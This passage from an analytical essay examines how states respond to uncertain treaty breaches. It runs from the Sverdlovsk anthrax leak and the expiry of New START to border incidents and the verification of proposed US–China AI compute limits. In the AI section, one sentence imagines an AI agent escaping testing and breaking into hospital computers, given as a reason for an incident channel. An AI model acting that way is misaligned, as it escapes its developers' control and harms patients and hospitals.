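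Washington later withdrew the charge about test yields, and scientists who examined samples of "yellow rain", the alleged toxin, found that much of it was bee droppings. But the charge about Sverdlovsk was right. A laboratory there had accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The leak was an accident, but the laboratory belonged to a large and deliberate biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised not to have. The programme was probably a more dangerous breach than the radar, although the evidence for it had been much easier to dispute.

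A government that ignored every ambiguous charge would have overlooked the worst violation, while one that retaliated against every charge would have punished the Soviet Union for tests that were probably legal. Soviet accusations against the United States similarly mixed disputes over facts with disputes over the treaties' wording. Where facts are in doubt, the accused state can offer access that would be damaging for a guilty state to grant. A visit by foreign doctors with full access to Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have revealed far more than another denial. A refusal would have been informative too, although states also refuse visits to protect lawful secrets.

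### The end of New START

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, citing sanctions and travel restrictions, and in January 2023 the United States reported to Congress that Russia was not complying. On 21 February, President Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty but keep to its numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

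The American response closely followed the rules on countermeasures. The United States withheld its twice-yearly data on its forces, and in June it stopped most notifications about the movement and status of its missiles. It also withdrew visas for Russian inspectors and stopped sharing test data. Each measure concerned obligations that Russia had stopped performing, and none added weapons. The United States continued to observe the numerical limits and said it would reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance.

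Russia did not return to compliance. Withholding information is also an awkward way to retaliate, because it makes both sides more likely to misread each other. In the earlier example of a 500-launcher limit, state A responds to estimates above 530, and its estimates have a standard error of 10. If the loss of inspections and data doubled that error, the annual chance of a false alarm would rise from 0.13 per cent to 6.7 per cent, and the chance of missing a dangerous total of 560 would rise by the same amount. The United States had some excuse, because Russia had already cut off its own information and American restraint would not have restored it.

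In its report on 2024, the State Department concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times, but had not gone far above it. The United States did not respond by adding warheads. This was sensible by the test of military significance, because a small excess among more than 1,500 warheads would not have changed the balance. Without inspections, nobody could be sure there was an excess at all.

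New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When those six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. By then Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov was accusing Washington of choosing an arms race (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). In September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

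On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a common ceiling. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. On 5 December the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, doubted that restoring the old agreements would be useful and said Russia also had to consider British and French weapons, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе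 возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

*Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) describes this as the first time since the 1970s without enforceable constraints on nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia still have a 1988 agreement to announce launches of long-range missiles, which did not depend on New START. Otherwise, cost, production capacity and the prospect of a matching build-up hold them back. These restraints work best against weapons that each side can see. Each side can use satellites to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on a missile, which New START inspectors used to check on site. Either country could put extra warheads on its existing missiles, and the other would have to decide how to respond without a legal limit to compare them with or a right to inspect the missiles.

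## How states have responded to apparent breaches

Now that New START has expired, past behaviour is one of the few guides to how the United States or Russia would respond to unusual activity at the other's missile bases. Political scientists have measured how closely a state's conduct follows its rival's and how often it does not respond to a hostile act. Breaches of arms treaties are too rare, and too often secret, for much statistical work, so most of the evidence comes from diplomacy, wars and ceasefires.

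### Reciprocity in news reports

Researchers usually begin by listing each act by one government towards another that appears in news reports, such as signing an agreement or expelling a diplomat, and scoring it on a scale from friendly to hostile. A statistical model then predicts each state's behaviour from its own recent acts and those of its rival. If the rival's acts improve the prediction, the state seems to be responding to them and not just continuing its own past behaviour.

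Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), studied the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They found reciprocity among all three countries, whose relations improved by "two steps forward, one step back". Their companion article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), criticised most earlier studies for concentrating on the two superpowers. If the United States and the Soviet Union both soften in response to something China does, a model that leaves out China may make them appear to be responding to each other.

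During the war in Bosnia, Western governments argued over whether Serb forces would return restraint or exploit it. In 1997 Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse studied the question using computer-coded news reports. They found reciprocity between the warring sides, and signs that Serb forces treated the Bosnian government better after outside powers put pressure on the Serbs. But in weekly counts of civilians killed or harmed, the Bosniac side became more violent towards civilians when Serb atrocities increased, while Serb violence did not depend on what the Bosniac side had done.

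A follow-up study, *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, covered twelve pairs of opponents or neighbours. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict reciprocated, and so did most of the others. Only a few responded significantly to US actions.

These studies estimate an average response, so they can miss forgiveness. Suppose that when a rival's hostility rises by ten points, a state's own hostility rises by three points on average. The state might be answering every hostile act at 30 per cent strength, or answering three acts in ten at full strength and ignoring the rest. Both patterns would produce the same average, although partial matching and random forgiveness had different effects on feuds and on cheating in the earlier models.

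In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Lebovic (2003) estimated how the chance of retaliation changed with the intensity of a hostile act, and from this calculated a tolerance threshold below which a state was unlikely to retaliate. He used two large collections of events covering American and Soviet behaviour towards all other states from 1948 to 1978, and towards each other until 1991. Both countries let some hostile acts pass, especially when relations with the other state had been cooperative, but the United States did so far more. It tolerated acts of varying intensity from many countries, and it tolerated Soviet hostility for long periods when the Soviet Union was not tolerating American hostility.

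Lebovic's explanation is that a dominant state can safely ignore small challenges. If so, the threshold for retaliation depends on power as well as the quality of the evidence, and a weaker state may retaliate over something a stronger one would overlook. The American record also fits the earlier calculation that one forgiving state can keep a relationship from collapsing when its partner is strict, but it is a weak test because fear of nuclear war gave both governments another reason to stop quarrels from growing.

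### When soldiers break the rules

The laws of war offer a closer parallel to accidental breaches, because soldiers often break them without orders. A government may intend to protect prisoners while a frightened or vengeful platoon shoots them, and the enemy sees only the shooting. The political scientist James Morrow has studied how states respond. According to the New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, his data cover all wars between states from 1899 to 1991. For each pair of opponents, he scored both sides on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons.

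Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports 947 scores for which he had direct evidence.

| Level of compliance | Share of scores |
|---|---|
| Full | 41% |
| High | 32% |
| Low | 21% |
| None | 6% |

The two sides' scores tend to move together. In a slightly larger set, opponents had the same level of compliance 54 per cent of the time, compared with roughly a third expected by chance, and were more than one level apart in only 7 per cent of cases. But responses generally did not match the violations that set them off, so this was not tit-for-tat. Some of the similarity may have causes other than retaliation. In Morrow's model of the battlefield, soldiers who expect the enemy to kill prisoners may stop taking the risk of accepting surrenders, even before anyone has committed a violation. Harsh fighting can also worsen both sides' conduct at once.

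Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers cannot use unless commanders supply them, and worst on the treatment of civilians, whom any armed soldier can rob or kill. Among the rules in between, those that mainly bound pilots, ship captains and local commanders were followed better than those that any private could break. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reports the same ordering. He attributes it to noise from unauthorised acts, which makes it hard to tell whether the enemy is trying to comply. Noise probably explains part of the ordering, but civilians are also tempting targets who can seldom hit back.

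States do not seem more lenient when soldiers act on their own. Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, found that states were more likely to respond in kind to violations by individuals than to violations ordered by a government. Morrow's 2009 analysis found no significant difference, though responses to individuals' acts may have been slightly stronger. He suggests that retaliation can push a government to discipline its troops but may not change a deliberate policy. This is close to Downs's argument that tolerance makes leaders careless. The victims may also not have known, or believed, that the violation was unauthorised.

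This pattern is discouraging for accidental breaches, although violations by individuals were milder than those that were government policy. The offending side still had high compliance in about two-thirds of cases where individuals were responsible, whereas compliance was low or absent in nearly three-fifths of cases where the violations were government policy.

When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, reciprocity was 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more common. A treaty may therefore deter more violations but also make states more likely to respond to an accidental one.

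Morrow also looked for sides that behaved well while their opponents committed frequent, major violations. In most of these cases, the well-behaved side had little means of retaliating. It deliberately chose not to retaliate in only seven cases, all concerning the treatment of the wounded. This shows that states rarely tolerate large, repeated violations, but it doesn't show how they treat small ones. Because each side gets one score per issue for a whole war, the data cannot show whether the first few incidents went unanswered.

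The laws of war differ from arms treaties in how a state may respond to a breach. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) explains that the Geneva Conventions promise protection "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does, although soldiers and governments still expect restraint to be mutual. A state may legally suspend a launcher limit after a material breach, but it may not kill prisoners because the enemy has done so.

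### How ceasefires survive accidents

Accidental violations can threaten ceasefires as well as arms agreements, since a patrol that strays across the line can restart a war neither government wants. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, after allowing for how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been and how strong each side was. The terms that mattered included demilitarised zones, joint commissions for settling disputes, peacekeepers and explicit guarantees from outside powers.

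According to Fortna's *Peace Time*, states usually agree to stronger terms when peace is hardest to keep, which would make those terms look less effective than they are. This counts against the possibility that stronger terms simply reflect a stronger wish for peace.

Fortna (2004) shows in *Interstate Peacekeeping* how large this distortion can be. She examined all 48 ceasefires between pairs of states in wars that ended from 1946 to 1997. War broke out again in more than half of the cases with international monitors or peacekeepers, and in only a fifth of those without. Peacekeepers tended to go where neither side had won clearly, and peace was fragile there anyway. After controlling for this and other differences, Fortna found that their presence cut the risk of another war by more than 85 per cent. For example, a ceasefire with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year has a 35 per cent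 chance of lasting ten years, and cutting the annual risk by 85 per cent raises this to 86 per cent.

Unarmed monitors did nearly as well as armed forces, so physical obstruction is unlikely to be the main reason. Fortna points to what happens after an incident, when a government whose border post has come under fire can lodge a complaint and wait for an investigation instead of shooting back or looking weak. Monitors can also bring local commanders together before their superiors become involved. But she cautions that statistics cannot show which mechanism is at work. A state that plans to attack is less likely to accept monitors, so some of the effect may come from what consent reveals about a government's plans. The 85 per cent figure applies only to peacekeeping, not to joint commissions or demilitarised zones.

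An article in Good Authority applies similar findings to the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. It notes that the agreement's "buffer zones" would contain Israeli troops, so they would not separate the two sides as a demilitarised zone does. This matters for accidents because a soldier who makes a mistake in a buffer zone may still be within range of the enemy.

The kinds of violence researchers count also affect how well a ceasefire seems to work. Monthly data on ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 2020 provide only limited evidence that violence fell overall. Battlefield fighting dropped more sharply than other kinds of violence, including attacks on civilians. Counting only battles would therefore overestimate compliance, at least if the terms also protected civilians.

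### What an unanswered breach can mean

None of these datasets records what a government believed when it held back, so researchers have to infer forgiveness from the lack of a response, which can have several other causes. Suppose that one state commits 100 breaches and a second state publicly responds to 60. Of the remaining 40, the second state fails to notice 15, raises 10 in private, has no means of responding to 5 and forgives 10. An outsider would see no response to 40 per cent of the breaches, although the second state forgave only about 12 per cent of those it noticed.

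Private settlements distort the record further because the breach itself may be missing from it. A researcher working from newspapers in the spring of 1975 would have found no trace of the private exchange over the Soviet SA-5 radar, one of the more successful consultations under SALT I. The data are therefore more useful for showing that hostility tends to bring hostility than for measuring how often governments excuse mistakes. Single incidents where more is known about what each side saw and did can help with the second question.

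### A Russian bomber on the Turkish border, 2015

On 24 November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey told the UN Security Council that two aircraft of unknown nationality had ignored ten warnings in five minutes and then crossed into its airspace for 17 seconds. Russia denied that the bomber had crossed the border or received any warning. Turkey's figures are a little odd, because a jet that covered the stated 1.15 miles in 17 seconds would have been flying at about 240 miles an hour, which is slow for a Su-24.

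Turkey had decided to fire long before those 17 seconds. In June 2012 Syria had shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet that Ankara said had strayed briefly over the border. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, protested that a short border violation could never justify an attack, but announced that Turkish forces would from then on treat any military unit approaching from Syria as a threat. Russian jets crossed the same border twice in early October 2015. Moscow blamed bad weather for one crossing, while NATO's secretary general said the crossings did not look like accidents. Turkey protested and repeated that it would enforce its rules.

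Syrian rebels killed the bomber's pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt. Russia did not attack Turkey in return, but it moved advanced air-defence missiles to Syria, stopped charter flights to Turkey and banned many Turkish foods. Russian visits to Turkey fell from about 3.6 million in 2015 to fewer than 900,000 in 2016, though bombings and a coup attempt also kept tourists away that year. The two governments began to repair relations only in June 2016, after Erdoğan, by then president, sent a letter of regret.

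### Four bullets in the Korean demilitarised zone, 2020

At about 7.41 am on 3 May 2020, four heavy machine-gun rounds from North Korea hit a South Korean guard post inside the demilitarised zone. South Korean soldiers fired back 32 minutes later, in two bursts of about 15 rounds each. Nobody on the southern side was hurt, the North reported no casualties, and the shooting stopped.

The 1953 armistice forbids hostile acts in the Demilitarized Zone, and a 2018 military agreement between the two Koreas called for repeated warnings before either used force. South Korea's military thought the North Korean shots were probably accidental because there was thick fog, the North Korean guards were likely changing shifts, and farmers on the northern side carried on working. But South Korean soldiers had already returned fire under their own standing procedures, which were meant to show that any shooting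 would bring a response.

The UN Command, the American-led body that oversees the southern half of the demilitarised zone, found that both sides had broken the armistice. It established who had fired and when, but even with a long-standing armistice and a demilitarised zone in place, it could not determine whether the North had fired on purpose. The North Korean army acknowledged the Command's request for information but did not supply any. South Korea objected that the investigators had criticised its response without being able to examine the North's side of the incident.

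### An Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile without a live warhead crossed into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside the country. Pakistani radar had picked it up over India before it turned towards Pakistan. It was in the air for less than seven minutes. It damaged some property but killed nobody.

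No agreement between the two countries directly addressed accidental missile launches. Their 1991 agreement on airspace violations requires combat aircraft to stay at least ten kilometres from the other side's airspace. If one crosses inadvertently, its government must investigate promptly and report the results to the other air force. This procedure does not cover missiles. A 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but it excludes cruise missiles, and a government could not give advance notice of an accidental launch in any case.

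Pakistan publicly described the flight the next day, and on 11 March India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan summoned an Indian diplomat, asked why India had not used the hotline between the two militaries, and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August India dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures. It later told a court that the incident had cost the state 240 million rupees, around $3 million.

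Press reports said that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for a counterstrike but held back because the Indian launch looked like a mistake. The evidence available that evening supported this reading, since a deliberate attack would probably have involved more than one missile and a more valuable target than a field near a provincial town.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Turkey, 2015 | South Korea, 2020 | Pakistan, 2022 |
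|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | About 5 minutes, including 17 seconds of crossing | Fired back after 32 minutes | Under 7 minutes of flight, but no deadline afterwards |
| Recent similar incidents | Two crossings in October | None reported since the 2018 agreement | None reported |
| Other side's explanation | Denied the crossing | None | Admitted an accident after two days |
| Response | Shot down the bomber | Two bursts of gunfire | Diplomatic protest |
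| Deaths | Two | None reported | None |

Turkey and South Korea both had a standing rule that required soldiers to respond before anyone could establish intent. Lack of time could explain the Turkish decision, because a pilot cannot consult the other government in 17 seconds, but South Korea had half an hour and also fired. Pakistan could not stop the missile, and once it had landed, Pakistan lost nothing by waiting to find out more. A country that can shoot at an intruder may therefore face a harder choice than one that cannot.

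The earlier crossings gave Turkey better reason to suspect a pattern than the other two had. But they could also have resulted from Russian pilots habitually flying too close to the border while bombing targets in northern Syria. Many of those targets belonged to rebels whom Turkey supported, so Turkey's dispute with Russia extended well beyond airspace.

India's admission probably helped to keep the matter closed, but it came too late to explain Pakistan's restraint during the first two days. Differences in power do not explain much either. On Lebovic's account, the stronger state should be more tolerant, and Russia did avoid a military response to the loss of its bomber. But Pakistan and Turkey were both the weaker state in their disputes, and only Turkey fired.

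Three incidents are too few to show which of these explanations is right. The Turkish incident was the only one with recent similar incidents, a war next door, a piloted target and a suspected violator that denied the basic facts, and it was the only one in which anybody died. Any of these differences, or all of them together, would fit the outcome equally well. The three incidents are also well known because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample of accidental breaches.

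Comparing one country's responses to two similar incidents removes some of these differences. On 29 January 2016, two months after the shoot-down, Turkey said that another Russian bomber had crossed its border and ignored warnings. Russia again denied it. This time Turkey summoned the ambassador and did not fire. The border, the rival and the war were the same, but Turkey now knew the plane was Russian and knew the consequences of shooting one down. Russia had also moved air-defence missiles within range, so Turkey may have held back because it was deterred, not because it was willing to tolerate the violation.

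A better test would compare many similar crossings, including the uneventful ones. Greece counted more than 2,000 violations of its airspace by Turkish aircraft in 2014 and shot down none of the aircraft. Many of the violations were ambiguous, because Greece claims airspace out to ten nautical miles from its coasts and Turkey recognises only six. Greek pilots regularly went up to intercept the aircraft, but they usually escorted them away.

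## Uncertain compliance in agreements between states to limit AI

No treaty limits the most advanced AI systems, so no government has yet had to decide how to respond to an apparent breach of one. The United States and China took a smaller step when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

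### The incident channel

The agreement is very short, taking up three sentences in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In the Chinese text, the next exchange was to take place "in November 2026", while the White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "by November". The White House text also calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither text defines what counts as an incident.

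*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the US and Chinese governments still had to settle: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

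Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). On 24 November, Abiri's commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the dialogue has taken place or that the channel is working.

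The American and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that it did not survive the change of American administration. The SCC, by contrast, kept meeting regularly through several changes of president. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to make a similar habit of talking before they need to.

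Even without a treaty, the channel could prevent some mistaken retaliation. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that each side could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for intentional escalation. Suppose an AI agent escaped during testing at a Chinese company and broke into American hospital computers. The US government would have good reason to suspect an attack unless the Chinese government quickly explained what had happened. India took two days to explain its stray missile in 2022, which would be a long time if the agent were still spreading.

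### What a monitor would have to estimate

The most discussed treaty design applies to training compute, and could either cap the size of training runs or require states to declare large ones in advance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines an agreement between the United States and China that would forbid runs above a certain size unless the state declared them and allowed monitoring. A duty to declare tolerates accidents better than a cap does, because a state that forgot to declare a run can still declare it late, while a run that exceeded a cap may already have produced a forbidden model.

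Four numbers determine the size of a run:

training compute = chips × calculations per second at full speed × utilisation × seconds of running time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' full speed that a run achieves. Suppose an agreement limits each run to 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and a developer uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 116 days. The run takes 4 × 10²⁶ calculations, or 80 per cent of the limit.

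Another government may not know how many chips the developer has. It can find a large data centre by satellite, but it cannot see how many chips are inside, how many have failed or how many have not been installed. Sales records help, but they omit smuggled chips.

Utilisation is even harder to judge from outside, because it depends on the developer's software and network and on how often equipment fails. An observer who counted the chips correctly but assumed 55 per cent utilisation instead of the actual 40 would estimate the run at 5.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, 10 per cent over the limit.

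A developer can also split a run across sites. Four data centres that each performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations would together break the limit, though each would look legal on its own. Honest companies run unrelated jobs at several sites and move large files between them, so they may look as if they are splitting a run. The treaty's wording could also cause doubt. If a company trains a model to 80 per cent of the limit and adds another 30 per cent a year later, lawyers could argue over whether this was one run or two.

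Many clusters do both civilian and military work. Suppose a cluster performs 12 × 10²⁶ calculations in a year, and its government declares 4 × 10²⁶ as training and calls the rest classified. The classified share is large enough to hide a forbidden training run, but the government's declaration may be accurate.

Efficiency gains can defeat the purpose of a compute limit even if every state obeys it. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, after three years a legal training run could achieve what would once have taken eight times the limit. Daley adds that developers can gain new capabilities without a new training run by using more computation for each answer from a finished model. The parties could lower the limit every year, but a run that was legal when it began might then become illegal before it ended.

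Real breaches can happen by accident too. Companies would carry out most of the runs that governments had promised to limit. If a company planned a run of 4.8 × 10²⁶ calculations and had to repeat 5 per cent of it after equipment failures, it would slightly exceed the limit without anyone intending to cheat.

### A legal run that looks illegal

Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is smaller than their sum. If the standard errors are 15 per cent for the number of chips, 25 per cent for utilisation and 8 per cent for running time, the combined standard error is the square root of 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.08², or about 30 per cent.

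For the run at 80 per cent of the limit, a standard error of 30 per cent equals 24 per cent of the limit. The true figure is 20 points, or 0.83 standard errors, below the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the observer will mistake this legal run for an illegal one about one time in five. If the error came from one wrong assumption about utilisation, a whole series of legal runs might look illegal, as Soviet nuclear tests did under the wrong bias correction.

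Access to the developer's logs could remove most of the error in utilisation. Without that error, the combined figure falls to 17 per cent. The table compares responding to any reading above the limit with responding only to readings above 130 per cent of the limit.

| Standard error | Respond to readings above | Legal run at 80% read as too large | Run at 150% missed | Run at 200% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
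| 30% | the limit | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 30% | 130% of the limit | 2% | 33% | 12% |
| 17% | the limit | 7% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 17% | 130% of the limit | 0.01% | 22% | 2% |

With the poorer measurements, an agreed margin nearly eliminates false alarms, but a training run 50 per cent over the limit goes undetected one time in three. The margin is acceptable only if such a run is not especially dangerous. Without a margin, a developer that wanted to keep its risk of a false alarm to 1 in 40 would have to stop at 63 per cent of the limit with the poorer measurements and 75 per cent with the better ones.

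### Proposals for checking and responding

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Redundancy makes cheating harder to hide, but its effect on false alarms depends on how a government combines the results. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 5 per cent of legal runs and catches 60 per cent of illegal ones. A government that acted on any single alarm would catch nearly every illegal run but wrongly suspect 26 per cent of legal ones. If it waited for two alarms, it would wrongly suspect only 3 per cent and still catch 96 per cent of illegal runs. Waiting for a second alarm works less well if the layers share a weakness, such as the same outdated figure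 for a chip's speed.

Some of the devices for verifying AI agreements do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can read a data centre's logs does not need to estimate its utilisation. Harack and colleagues (2025) examine several possible agreements in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* and argue that their political feasibility may depend on whether states can verify compliance.

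The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes further in its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, one five-hundredth of the hypothetical limit above. States could raise ambiguous situations and ask for challenge inspections. The harshest responses include sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware, but except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. This order gives an innocent state several chances to clear itself. The exception for emergencies is more worrying, because that is when a government has the least time to check whether the alarm is false.

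Daley also proposes graduated consequences, starting, for instance, with closer inspection or the suspension of the suspected state's market access. However, the article expresses doubt that better monitoring will settle how much evidence is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, but Washington wanted seven. If 20 tremors a year had looked suspicious and one had been a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 15 per cent chance of examining it with three inspections and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Even with such percentages from seismologists, politicians still had to decide which was adequate.

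AI could make this worse because monitoring data reveal more than compliance. A rival might learn from chip numbers and network traffic how fast a country can mobilise its computing power or how a leading company organises its research, and AI may let it extract more from the same data later. A state that fears this will restrict access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty can use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which strengthen the original fear. Better monitoring could make alarms more doubtful in O'Neill's game by deterring real cheats, but Daley worries that it could prevent an agreement altogether.

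Daley suggests designing monitoring so that inspectors learn whether a state complied and as little else as possible, while the inspected state can check what information left the site. Daley also suggests that experts from both sides test claims about evasion before negotiating positions become fixed, using agreed assumptions and publishing their ranges of uncertainty. The scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban spent two decades on similar work. Daley thinks AI experts will need much shorter cycles.

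### A pause that becomes harder to keep

A government that suspects a breach also needs to know how long it can wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rivals stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Both sides' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme can advance faster the later it starts. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it began after a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

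The table gives one country's payoff in Gan's main example.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and of strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally unless one secretly advances and the other does not respond, in which case the first takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Countries that survive and share control each receive 1 + 2 = 3, so mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

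The game has five steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, the average number of findings per month against a country that is cheating. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27*m*.
3. Both choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one advances, the monitors may find out before the time for a useful response runs out.
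5. If they do, the other country either restarts its own programme, which leads to a race, or keeps waiting.

The threat to restart the race is believable because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* before subtracting the cost of monitoring. A state gains nothing by cheating if *q* is at least 32 per cent, so monitors can deter cheating even if they would fail to catch about two-thirds of it in time.

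The cost of monitoring sets the other bound. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most 0.056. At that rate, monitors need 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret programme. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

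The date depends heavily on the assumptions, which Gan presents as illustrative. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs a month to restart, the date falls to month 14.8. A verified promise that both will do equally good safety research delays it to month 25.5. When the rivals have equal capability and computing power and a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement works at the example's monitoring cost. Plan A, the proposal Gan set out to test, calls for a five-year pause.

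### If the monitors can be wrong

Monitors in Gan's game never wrongly accuse a country of cheating, though Gan acknowledges that false findings could make agreement harder. The game's payoffs can be used to estimate how much harder. Suppose that monitors have a probability *p* of wrongly accusing one of two compliant countries during the period under review, and that any finding leads to a race. The value of compliance then falls from 2.5 to 2.5 − 1.5*p*. Monitors must therefore be more likely to catch cheating in order to deter it, while each country is willing to pay less for monitoring.

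| Chance of a false finding | Cheats the monitors must catch | Shortest workable response time | Agreement works until |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6.9 months | month 19 |
| 5% | 35% | 8.2 months | month 13 |
| 10% | 39% | 9.8 months | month 8 |
| 20% | 45% | 13.6 months | never |

The observer in the earlier example had a 20 per cent chance of misreading a single legal run, and that chance of a false finding is enough to prevent the agreement. A rule of restarting after every alarm would therefore not work with measurements this inaccurate.

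Checking an alarm before acting on it takes time, but it can still extend the agreement. Suppose a month of consultation and inspection clears up four in five false findings, reducing their probability from 10 to 2 per cent, and delays any restart by a month. The agreement then works until about month 13 instead of month 8. If the same process takes two months, the agreement works until month 9. If it takes three, the agreement works only until month 5, which is worse than not consulting.

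With these payoffs, O'Neill's formula implies that a country should restart only when it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to be cheating. If the rival is innocent, restarting cuts the country's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. If the rival is cheating, waiting leaves the country with 0.6 instead of 1.0, a loss of 0.4. In the earlier example, a reading above the limit is about four times as likely from a run at 150 per cent of the limit as from one at 80 per cent. A government that had thought the larger run 10 per cent likely would raise that to 32 per cent after such a reading, which is high enough to justify urgent questions but too low to justify restarting.

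### How far arms-control experience applies

Consultation and agreed error margins are the arms control practices that would carry over most easily to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union used both when they disagreed about much else, and neither requires much trust. An AI treaty could state that a reading up to 30 per cent over the limit gives the other side a right to see the logs but does not count as a violation. The parties could also calibrate their methods, as nuclear testers did with explosions of known size. Each side would carry out a training run of known size while the other estimated its size from outside. Comparing the estimate with the known size would reveal errors that affect every reading in the same way.

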